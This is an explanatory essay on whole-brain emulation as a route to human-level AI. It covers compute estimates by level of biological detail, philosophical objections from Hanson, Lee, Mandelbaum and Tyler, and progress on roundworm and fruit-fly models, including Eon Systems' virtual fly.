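# Whole-brain emulation as a route to human-level AI, and whether uploads could become superhuman

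## What a brain emulation is and why it was proposed as a route to AI

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, use the scan to build a computer model of its parts and their interactions, and run the model on suitable hardware. If the copy were faithful enough, it would act much as the original brain did. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the engineering case. It was a roadmap written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford after a workshop there in May 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and Sandberg (2014) described the project as far beyond current capabilities and possibly not feasible even in theory.

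A neuron is a brain cell that fires an electrical pulse when it receives enough signals from other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. Synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes as an animal learns. According to Belkin's *Lena, or the road not taken*, a fruit fly's brain has 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, or several hundred synapses per neuron. A human brain has on the order of 100 billion neurons.

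A connectome is the map of which neurons in a brain connect to which. Neuroscientists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986 and have since completed others for the adult fruit fly. A connectome shows that one neuron has a synapse onto another, but not necessarily how strongly the receiving neuron responds.

An upload is an emulation of one particular person's brain, intended to preserve that person's mind. An emulated fruit fly would not be an upload in this sense. In *Lena*, the Sam Hughes short story that Belkin discusses, a man named Miguel Acevedo is uploaded. His scanned brain becomes an executable file, and millions of copies of it are running at any given moment.

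A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and researchers count FLOP to measure the total work in a computation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model of one mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s, and a model of the whole mouse brain about 10^14 FLOP/s. A computer that ran the whole-brain model for an hour would perform 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. An emulation needs a certain number of FLOP/s to run at the speed of the original brain, whereas training a machine-learning model takes a certain total number of FLOP, which a slower computer can perform over a longer time. The FLOP/s needed for a human brain depends steeply on how much biological detail the model includes.

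### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing "simulation" from "emulation", which are interchangeable in ordinary speech. A simulation, whatever its internal workings, produces the same outputs as its target when given the same starting conditions and inputs. An emulation produces those outputs because it has the same internal chain of causes as its target, at some chosen level of biological detail.

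Their example is a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce more text) trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain any physical trace of the memory, so it could either recall the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different mechanisms could produce the same text.

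Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its input. A rule f determines the brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g determines its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each model state is translated into the corresponding brain state. The diary-trained model can meet the condition on outputs, at least for the kind of text it has seen, with an F unrelated to neurons.

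Taken literally, this definition would probably rule out emulating a brain. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that a minute difference in the starting state grows until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard. Brains function despite a good deal of internal noise, so if a model's errors were smaller than that noise, its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. The model still could not predict what a person will do days later.

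An emulation also reproduces a system only down to a chosen level of detail. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor but ignores the underlying electronics. Researchers don't yet know which features of a brain an emulation must reproduce and which it can ignore, and the feasibility of whole-brain emulation depends on the answer. Authors also use the term "whole brain" loosely. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve it for models that include at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain, or about 126,000 neurons for the fruit fly.

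Success can also mean several things. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Above these they place emulations that are conscious and emulations that continue the original person, but they examine neither, because the philosophical difficulties are too great. A species-generic emulation would already be human-level AI, a system that can do intellectual work about as well as people do, but an upload has to meet a higher standard.

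### The case for emulation

Emulation appealed to people who expected AI to be very hard to design from scratch. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that this might prove to be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. Computers might then match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. If neuroscientists by that time had good models of synapses, cells or small clusters of cells, engineers could copy the software from a brain. The copies would also be worth a great deal of money. A copied contract lawyer, for example, would start work with everything the original knew, without having to be raised or trained, and the number of copies could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

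Sandberg and Bostrom also argued that emulation, though a formidable problem, had a well-defined goal that extensions of existing technology could plausibly reach, whereas artificial intelligence had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". An emulation project needs to scan a brain, turn the images into a model, and run the model. Engineers can track progress on each task through quantities such as a microscope's resolution or a computer's FLOP/s. In 2008, nobody could list comparable quantities for a program that thinks, so the contrast was fair.

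But a list of requirements measures the distance to the goal only if it is complete. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged this. They called brain emulation a theoretical technology, vulnerable to "handwaving", and adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing such a technology should also name its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. Mandelbaum (2022) makes the same point from philosophy in *Everything and More*. He grants that emulation looks attractive if a connectome is enough, because mapping connections is a hard engineering task with a clear endpoint and requires no conceptual breakthrough. If the brain's chemistry also matters to the mind, he argues, the way forward is much less clear.

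### Copying without understanding

Emulation seemed to offer a way to build AI without first explaining intelligence. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes it as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". This relies on an assumption called non-organicism, which holds that one can copy a brain by understanding its parts and their interactions, without understanding how the whole produces thought.

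Sandberg and Bostrom say that a builder would need a database of the brain's low-level parts, with their locations, types and connections. The builder would also need to know the rules by which each part passes from one state to the next, including the rules by which neurons and their connections change with experience, here called update rules. Knowing how a piece of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is organised and how it responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. Suppose, to take their example, that the brain binds the features of a concept together through synchronised oscillations, which arise from the properties of individual neurons and their networks. A model that got those properties right would oscillate in the same way, even if its builders had never heard of this theory.

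Even if non-organicism holds, an emulation requires accurate models of the brain's parts, and Sandberg and Bostrom list the possibility of such models as a separate assumption that could fail. They also concede that building an emulation would require some functional understanding. Researchers need theories to decide which data matter, and some grasp of the brain's higher-level activity to check whether a model is working. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains when scientists cannot explain them. Hanson answered that explanation is a matter of degree, and that an emulation requires an account of how each type of cell processes signals but not of why the arrangement works.

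### Old software on a new machine

Hanson's best-known defence of non-organicism is a comparison with computing. His 1994 essay likened uploading to "porting" a program, which means moving it to a new language or type of machine instead of writing a new one. He argued that a programmer can do this without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. He used a slightly different version in the interview with Horgan. Someone who wants an old program on a new computer can watch it run, guess how it works and write an imitation, or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program on it unchanged. Whoever writes the emulator must understand the old machine but not the program. Brain cells correspond to the old machine, and a person's mind corresponds to the program.

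The technology writer Timothy B. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, rejected both versions. He thought "porting" was the wrong word because it involves modifying software that one understands in some detail. He argued that emulation fails for a deeper reason, which is that brains have no specification. People design digital computers to a specification that states exactly which details matter and which an emulator can ignore. Anyone who models a natural system has to guess which details matter, and Lee expected the small errors in those guesses to snowball, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

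Pender, a commenter on Lee's post, replied that a brain model does not have to forecast anything, just as a weather model that cannot predict where it will rain next month can still produce realistic weather. This answers the argument from chaos and agrees with Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard. The worry about wrong guesses remains, since a model that omits something important may not behave like a brain at all. Hanson himself had expected that early models would probably go mad if they failed on a detail such as the hormonal regulation of emotions.

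Hanson replied to Lee in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that evolution had in effect done the designer's work. To function, a device that processes signals must keep its inputs and outputs separate from the countless other physical events inside it, a requirement that doesn't apply to weather. Hanson concluded that each type of brain cell should have a fairly simple description as a signal processor, which is all an emulator needs. As evidence, he cited the 200,000 people who by then had artificial ears, and people's ability to keep functioning after a blow to the head or a moderate dose of drugs.

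Lee answered that Hanson had changed the claim, since finding the brain's important signals means understanding the brain in some detail. He added that knowing a system's parts in detail may not make the whole system feasible to compute, and gave protein folding as his example. The example is weaker now that AlphaFold, a machine-learning system from Google DeepMind, can predict the structures of a great many proteins. But AlphaFold does not simulate the folding step by step, so its success is more encouraging for machine learning than for emulation.

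Hanson is right in principle that the lack of a written specification does not show that no simple description exists, but his evidence is weaker. An artificial ear replaces an organ at the edge of the nervous system, whose outputs researchers can measure, and a drugged brain still has all its parts. Hanson also lowered his standard during the exchange. He wanted machines that could replace human workers, for which "the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs" would do. Employers might accept that standard, though it may be too low for a person hoping to survive as an upload.

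### What machine learning changed

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before conventional human-level AI, which he thought would take centuries at past rates of progress. As Belkin observed in 2026, machine learning, not brain measurement, has since produced digital intelligence. AI systems already do much of the work that writers had imagined for uploads, including translation, report writing and software development. Their developers trained large models on large amounts of data without first working out how intelligence operates, and so avoided the design problem that had made copying a brain seem easier.

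Two claims about emulation still need testing. One is that it is misguided to forecast human-level AI from estimates of what a brain emulation needs. The other is that an upload cannot be superhuman unless we drop the assumption that its mind works like the copied person's or that it is the same person.

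## How much of a brain must be copied

No computer could track every molecule in a brain, so an emulation has to leave out most of the brain's physical detail. It can do so only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that its larger and slower processes do not depend on the particulars of its smaller and faster ones. An emulator can ignore an old computer's electronics because the computer's logic depends only on whether each voltage counts as a 0 or a 1. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small-scale flow too.

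Whole-brain emulation assumes that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is at least one cut-off below which a model can replace the details with something simpler. The cut-off might be at the synapse, where a simple rule for how strongly the synapse transmits could replace the chemistry inside it. It might be lower, at chemical concentrations, so that a model would track how much of a substance a region contains but not where each molecule is. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is less likely to be higher, at small columns of cortex, where individual neurons wouldn't matter. They mention experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, which suggests that a model can't always replace single cells with an average. They accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no cut-off exists.

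Hanson's argument that a signal-processing device must shield its signals from other physical events gives some reason to expect a cut-off in the detail that must be copied, but it doesn't show where that cut-off lies. Sandberg and Bostrom propose finding it by experiment. Researchers would model the same piece of nervous tissue at several levels of detail, with the finest model as the standard, and see how much they could simplify it before its behaviour changed.

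### Levels of detail and what they cost

At the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, John Fiala proposed a scale of possible brain models, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted into eleven levels. The coarsest treats the brain as a set of functional modules, and the finest includes quantum interactions between molecules. For eight of the levels, they estimated the FLOP/s needed to run a human brain at normal speed by multiplying the number of units in the model, the operations needed to update one unit, and the number of updates per second.

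| Level | What the model tracks | Units | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
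| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 states and locations | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Excluding simulations of individual molecules, the estimates run from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. The factors for level 4 multiply to 10^19, ten times the total in the roadmap, but an error of that size hardly matters across such a wide range. Between level 5 and level 9, the number of units rises a millionfold and the number of updates a hundredfold, so the total rises by a factor of 10^8. Using 100 billion neurons instead of 86 billion, both common figures for the human brain, changes the total by less than a fifth.

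The choice of level greatly affects how fast a computer could run the model. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If it could devote every operation to the model, it would run a level 4 brain somewhat faster than real time. To simulate one second of brain activity, it would need about an hour and a half at level 5 and about 18,000 years at level 9.

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed the necessary detail between levels 4 and 6, a range that covers seven orders of magnitude. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9, and that engineers could simplify later ones once they understood what mattered. The necessary detail may also depend on the goal. Fiala thought that capturing the differences between individual people's brains required at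 least level 4, and some participants put that threshold at level 5. A species-generic emulation might need less detail.

These totals are for copying the brain's own mechanism. A machine that matched the brain's abilities by another mechanism might need far fewer operations.

### Two reference models

Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the question by costing two particular models. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which treat each cell as a single point with a voltage u. The voltage rises with incoming current I and otherwise drains back towards its resting value:

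τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I

Here R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how fast the voltage decays. When the voltage u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. Updating such a neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. After each incoming pulse, the synapses in this model add a brief current that rises and then fades.

The more detailed model uses equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations describe the channels through which sodium and potassium ions cross the cell membrane, and solving them takes a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues divide each neuron into five compartments with their own voltages, so that its branches can do some processing. The synapses they model also weaken with use and recover within seconds.

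Most of the computation goes into simulating synapses. A conventional simulation updates each synapse about 10,000 times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived. With 10^14 synapses and ten operations per update, this requires 10^19 FLOP/s. In the data behind the 2025 estimates, the more detailed human model needs about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 98 percent of it for synapses. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the total by several orders of magnitude. Their much lower figure for the mouse, 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, is presumably based on this method, since it is far too small to cover constant updates to thousands of synapses. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need between 3 × 10^16 and 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

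By these estimates, a human-scale model would need a very large computing cluster, though within the range of the biggest AI companies have built. The estimates give little indication of whether the model would think, because both versions leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and the lasting changes in synapses that underlie memory. Zanichelli and colleagues say that five compartments per neuron may also be too few, and that very detailed models could need hundreds. They regard the necessary level of detail as an unanswered empirical question.

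### Mandelbaum's argument from brain chemistry

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, that the chemistry missing from the connectome undermines the case for emulation. The connectome, which many enthusiasts have treated as the physical basis of the mind, leaves out hormones, as well as neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which change how neurons respond to other signals.

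His next premise is that these substances change what neurons do. A neuromodulator can make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts instead, and it can switch a whole circuit on or off. In *C. elegans*, neuromodulators can affect every neuron and synapse. In people, drugs can quickly cause sleepiness, calm, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering any connections between neurons. Testosterone, cortisol and serotonin levels help to predict aggression. Two brains with the same connectome could therefore be in quite different psychological states.

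Mandelbaum concludes that anyone who accepts this evidence must choose between two positions. One is the biological theory of consciousness, which holds that conscious experience depends on the particular biological machinery of the brain, so software that reproduced everything neurons do would still feel nothing. The other is what he calls subneural functionalism. Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does. A belief, for example, is a state that perception can produce, that serves as a premise in reasoning, and that combines with desires to produce action. Subneural functionalists keep this definition but place the relevant functions below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below.

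He thinks both positions weaken the case for emulation. A digital copy would not be conscious if the biological theory is true. Under subneural functionalism, builders would have to collect and understand much more than a map of connections, so emulation would lose the advantage it would have under non-organicism. In the worst case, they would have to copy the brain molecule by molecule, which he considers infeasible even in the medium to long term.

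### Testing the argument

Strong evidence about neuromodulators rules out an emulation built from a connectome alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom had not proposed one. They called modelling all modulatory interactions "probably crucial", because these affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Their level 5 includes the state of modulation in each part of a neuron, and level 6 adds chemical concentrations. They also allowed for hormones and other signals from the body, which they expected to take little computing power to simulate because these mostly change no faster than once a second.

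Subneural functionalism also doesn't contradict non-organicism. If the relevant parts are smaller and more numerous than neurons, builders have more to measure, but they still don't have to explain how the whole produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the need for understanding to fall at finer levels, because physicists understand basic mechanics better than anyone understands the function of a brain region. Computing power becomes scarce instead, since moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the amount required by ten million. The argument therefore casts doubt on two of their other assumptions, that a usable cut-off exists and that a real computer could run the model.

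It also matters whether a scanner could collect the extra data. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all existing connectomes, show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor in their membrane, yet they look the same as working ones in these images. Expansion microscopy is more promising. Researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, while keeping the labels they have attached to particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues report an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, fine enough to trace densely packed neurons. Some properties may be readable from shape alone, since a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength in experiments on one region of mouse cortex.

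A scan of dead tissue cannot show how chemical signals rise and fall in a living brain. Researchers track these changes with fluorescent sensors, which exist for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and neuropeptides. An emulation could generate the fluctuations itself, without a recording of each one, if it had accurate rules for how cells release and absorb each substance, but researchers would have to work out those rules. Sandberg and Bostrom rated undiscovered neuromodulators a "minor" problem for implementation, reasoning that they would resemble known ones. That rating is in some tension with their own remark that measuring and modelling all these interactions would be a sizeable challenge.

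The biological theory is harder to test. One argument for it, from the philosopher Ned Block, relies on an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When a cue after the display indicated which row to report, they could name three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of all twelve. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters but can reason about and report only a few, and therefore that consciousness cannot simply be availability to reasoning and speech.

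If Block is right about the letters, the experiment counts against one functional account of consciousness, but it doesn't show that consciousness requires living tissue. Another functional account could tie experience to the short-lived visual memory from which people read off the cued row, and an accurate emulation would have that memory too. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a live option.

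If the physical medium does matter, engineers might change the hardware instead of the program. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz (2026) argues that some analog computers are candidates for duplicating neural structures rather than simulating them. These computers use memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on past current, much as a synapse's strength depends on its past activity. Brinz makes this claim only relative to simple models of neural computation, and the hardware would be little help if consciousness depended on serotonin itself.

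### Would uploads without feelings do any work?

Mandelbaum argues that whether uploads feel anything should matter even to someone who wants only a capable machine. Uploads would need motivation to do any work, and wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Uploads without feelings would therefore seem to lack desires. On many theories they would also lack beliefs, because a state counts as a belief partly by combining with desires to produce action. They would then be "giant calculators" that nobody understood or knew how to control. He grants that cars and ordinary calculators do useful things without motives, but only because people have designed and operate them for a purpose. Part of the appeal of uploads was that nobody would have to design their purposes.

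An upload could lack feelings in two ways, with different consequences. If its builders leave out dopamine, it might well sit idle, because dopamine affects which signals neurons send. But it would then be an inaccurate copy, and better data could fix it. Now suppose the builders reproduce every effect dopamine has on neurons, but the biological theory is true and the upload feels nothing. Its neurons still send the same signals, so it starts work, acts bored and asks for a break, as the original would have, though a philosopher may deny that it has real desires. To show that such an upload would do nothing, Mandelbaum would need to show that feeling affects behaviour in ways that a copy of the brain's causal workings would miss, and the biological theory doesn't imply that.

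Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can do a person's job from one that has conscious experiences, and they think the first requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. Machine-learned systems support this view, since they do useful intellectual work although nobody has established that they feel anything. So building human-level AI probably doesn't require settling what consciousness is.

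The chemistry matters more to people who hope to survive as uploads. They need the model to be accurate, to be conscious, and to be them. Mandelbaum points out that traits such as energy and calm, which people often regard as central to who they are, do not appear in a connectome. A copy of an energetic person's wiring might be listless. It might still be useful for some tasks, but its mind would not work like the original's.

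### Update rules and frozen emulations

A brain also changes as it runs. The update rules describe these changes, which happen at different speeds. A synapse may become weaker or stronger for a few seconds after a burst of use. Other changes in strength last for hours or days, and neuroscientists think these underlie learning and memory. Over days to months, neurons grow new branches and connections and lose old ones.

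A well-studied rule for lasting change depends on the order in which two neurons fire. Let Δt be the time at which the receiving neuron fires minus the time at which the sending neuron fires. In the standard form of the rule, the synapse's strength w changes by

Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is positive, and Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt is negative.

The synapse thus grows stronger when the sender fires just before the receiver, and weaker when it fires just after. The constants A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋, typically tens of milliseconds, set how close together the two pulses must be. The rule takes little computation, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that its basic form cannot account for the effects of firing frequency or bursts. Better models are based on several pulses at once or on the calcium that flows into the synapse.

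A frozen emulation has no rules for lasting change. Both of the 2025 reference models would be frozen, since their synapses recover from use but do not change lastingly. Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation without any synaptic change to resemble a "severely confused mind" with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories. It might remember a few things briefly, because the brain may hold such information as continuing activity among neurons, and it could perhaps answer a question. But it could not learn a colleague's name or build on yesterday's work, so it would fail Sandberg and Bostrom's test for a species-generic emulation, which requires the full human capacity to learn.

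Large language models also run with fixed connection strengths after training, and they do a lot of useful work. But their designers built them to use a long written record of the task so far. A brain keeps most of its record by changing its synapses, so freezing them removes an ability that the rest of the brain relies on.

Adding the update rules may require much finer detail. Sandberg and Bostrom report that about 200 chemical species take part in changing synapses. They hoped that many of these were backups for a few core functions, and that a few variables per synapse would cover most of what researchers observe. They did not know whether a model would also have to include gene activity, which some lasting changes require. If it did, the emulation would need part of level 7, which the roadmap estimates at 10^26 FLOP/s. But that estimate assumes 10,000 updates a second, and gene activity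 changes over minutes or hours. Updating the same 10^19 quantities once a second would take 10^22 FLOP/s, no more than level 5 needs. For slow processes, computing power may therefore be less of an obstacle than discovering the rules.

The rules for how synapses change are hard to find because the most detailed scans destroy the tissue. Such a scan can show how strong a synapse was at one moment, but not how it would have changed the next day. Researchers can watch synapses change in living tissue, but they can't simultaneously follow the many molecules involved at fine resolution.

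Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. Hanson's evidence that people keep functioning on moderate doses of drugs mostly concerns how a brain behaves in the moment. Someone who has taken a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, may hold a sensible conversation and remember none of it later. An upload with accurate connections but slightly wrong update rules might likewise seem right when first switched on, then learn and develop in ways the original never would have.

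### Tyler's objection to the software comparison

The update rules also expose a weakness in Hanson's comparison between a brain and an old computer, in which brain cells are the machine and the mind is the program. In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler objects that people write an emulator for an old computer only because the programs they want to keep are more complicated than the emulator. In a brain, he argues, most of the complexity comes from the small-scale machinery and the environment, and the large-scale organisation mostly assembles itself as these two interact. The emulator would therefore be the hard part. Tyler adds that a brain has no natural division between a program and the machine that runs it.

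Part of this objection concerns how a brain develops, but an emulation would copy a brain that has already developed. Whatever the environment contributed to an adult's memories and skills has left physical traces, which a sufficiently good scan would record, so the emulation's builders would not have to reproduce the person's childhood.

The small-scale machinery is also largely shared. Neurons of the same type follow broadly similar rules, which researchers could work out once and apply to billions of cells. A rough comparison of sizes supports this reply. The human genome, which holds the instructions for building every type of cell, has about three billion letters and fits in less than a gigabyte. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the connections and states of a level 4 model would fill 8,000 terabytes, roughly ten million times as much. By that measure, nearly all the information lies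 in what the builders copy from the individual brain, as it does when someone moves a large program to a new machine.

But a short set of instructions can be very hard to carry out. The genome specifies which proteins to make, and chemistry determines what those proteins then do. To predict a neuron's behaviour from its genes, a builder would have to simulate that chemistry or find a simpler description of its effects. Tyler's objection is therefore a good reason to expect the emulator to take most of the research effort, even if it makes up a small part of the finished data.

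He is also right that a brain's program and machine are mixed together, since learning alters the synapses that process what comes next. This makes it difficult to extract the mind's program and run it separately. The New Atlantis breaks that project down into four questions: what the mind's program is, what instruction set it is written in, which brain structure is its basic unit, and which physical properties of the brain are irrelevant to that unit. An emulation that copied the machinery and everything stored in it could leave the first two questions unanswered, but building it would still require answers to the last two, which together amount to asking where the brain's scale separation lies.

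Tyler also argues more generally that engineers rarely copy biology so closely. They did not learn to fly by scanning birds, and submarines do not closely resemble fish. He expected other ways of building intelligent machines to arrive well before emulation became feasible, and thought few people would then want to pursue emulation. The comparison with flight suggests that people who want only a brain's abilities will usually find an easier way to get them, and the success of machine learning has so far supported this. The comparison doesn't show that an emulation would fail to work.

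## What has been emulated so far: worm, fly, mouse and human tissue

Nobody has yet emulated an animal's brain. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, models of hormones and some non-neuronal cells, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these. Models of small animals come closest, because researchers can map these animals' whole nervous systems and record from a large share of their neurons.

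Recordings matter because a wiring map doesn't show how strongly neurons affect one another. To record many neurons at once, researchers usually make them produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film them through a microscope. The figures below come mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
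| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete, for about ten animals | About 150 neurons, 1.7 times a second |
| Zebrafish larva (brain) | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80,000 neurons, once a second |
| Adult fruit fly (brain) | 140,000 | Complete, for both sexes | Upper third of the brain, about 10 times a second |
| Mouse (brain) | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of about 500, mostly not proofread | About 1 million neurons, twice a second |
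| Human (brain) | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of about 1.2 million, mostly not proofread | About 100 neurons from one electrode probe |

### The roundworm

Scientists have had a wiring map of *C. elegans* since 1986, yet they still can't reproduce most of what the worm does. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues spent about 15 years on the map, tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed electron-microscope images. They combined images from several worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons. Later maps of individual worms showed that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

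Signals in the worm's head often take different routes from those the map suggests, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from any synapse. Randi and colleagues showed this when they used light to activate neurons, recorded the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe. This finding supports Mandelbaum's argument from brain chemistry.

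The worm is small, but its movement makes it hard to record all its neurons. Schons notes that the head of a crawling worm swings nearly twice its own width each second, and that the body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once.

The most detailed worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into many compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel. The researchers matched five neurons to electrical recordings from real cells and assigned parameters to the rest according to their function. An optimiser then adjusted the synapses until the activity of the simulated neurons rose and fell together in much the same pattern as in a living worm. Connected to a virtual body with 96 muscles, the model moved towards a chemical attractant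 in a realistic zigzag.

BAAIWorm doesn't reproduce the worm's other behaviours, such as sleep, learning, or searching for food after a meal runs out. No worm model includes neuropeptides, the small signalling proteins that worms use heavily. The match with recorded activity is also fairly weak evidence, because the model was optimised to produce it, and quite different synapse settings might have matched the recordings equally well. A stricter test would be to silence neurons one at a time in both the model and the worm and compare the results.

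Other researchers have tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They extrapolated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly provides the best evidence so far that a wiring map can yield a working model. The FlyWire project used software to trace the neurons in a female fly's brain, and correcting the software's errors took 33 person-years. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a model with about 127,400 simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron by the chemical the sending neuron was predicted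 to release.

The model had one adjustable number, which scaled the effect of every synapse in the brain. Shiu and colleagues set it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct.

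The researchers could adjust only one number, so the model's accuracy must come largely from the wiring. This is encouraging for non-organicism, because nobody had to program the feeding circuit. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, two well-studied reflexes in which signals pass quickly from the senses to the muscles. The model's neurons stay silent until a signal reaches them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also leaves out gap junctions and treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals. It has no update rules, so it cannot learn.

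### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly with Shiu's model as its brain. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and begins to eat. The company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The launch text, in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives the accuracy of Shiu's model as 95 percent, while the 2025 report that Shiu co-wrote gives 91 percent.

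Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work more modestly, as an integration of published components. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads through the model for 15 milliseconds, then the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Separate controllers turn these commands into movement, the movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

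| Behaviour | What the wiring determines | What Eon added |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | How signals from taste neurons reach MN9 | The strength of the taste signal and the feeding movement |
| Grooming | How signals from touch neurons in the antennae reach the neurons that command grooming | The "virtual dust" that triggers the touch neurons, and the leg movements |
| Walking and turning | The activity of a few neurons linked to speed and steering | The conversion of that activity into speed and direction, and leg controllers trained to imitate real flies |
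| Vision | Much of the structure of a separate model of the visual system, whose other settings came from training | The link between the two models, which so far hardly affects behaviour |

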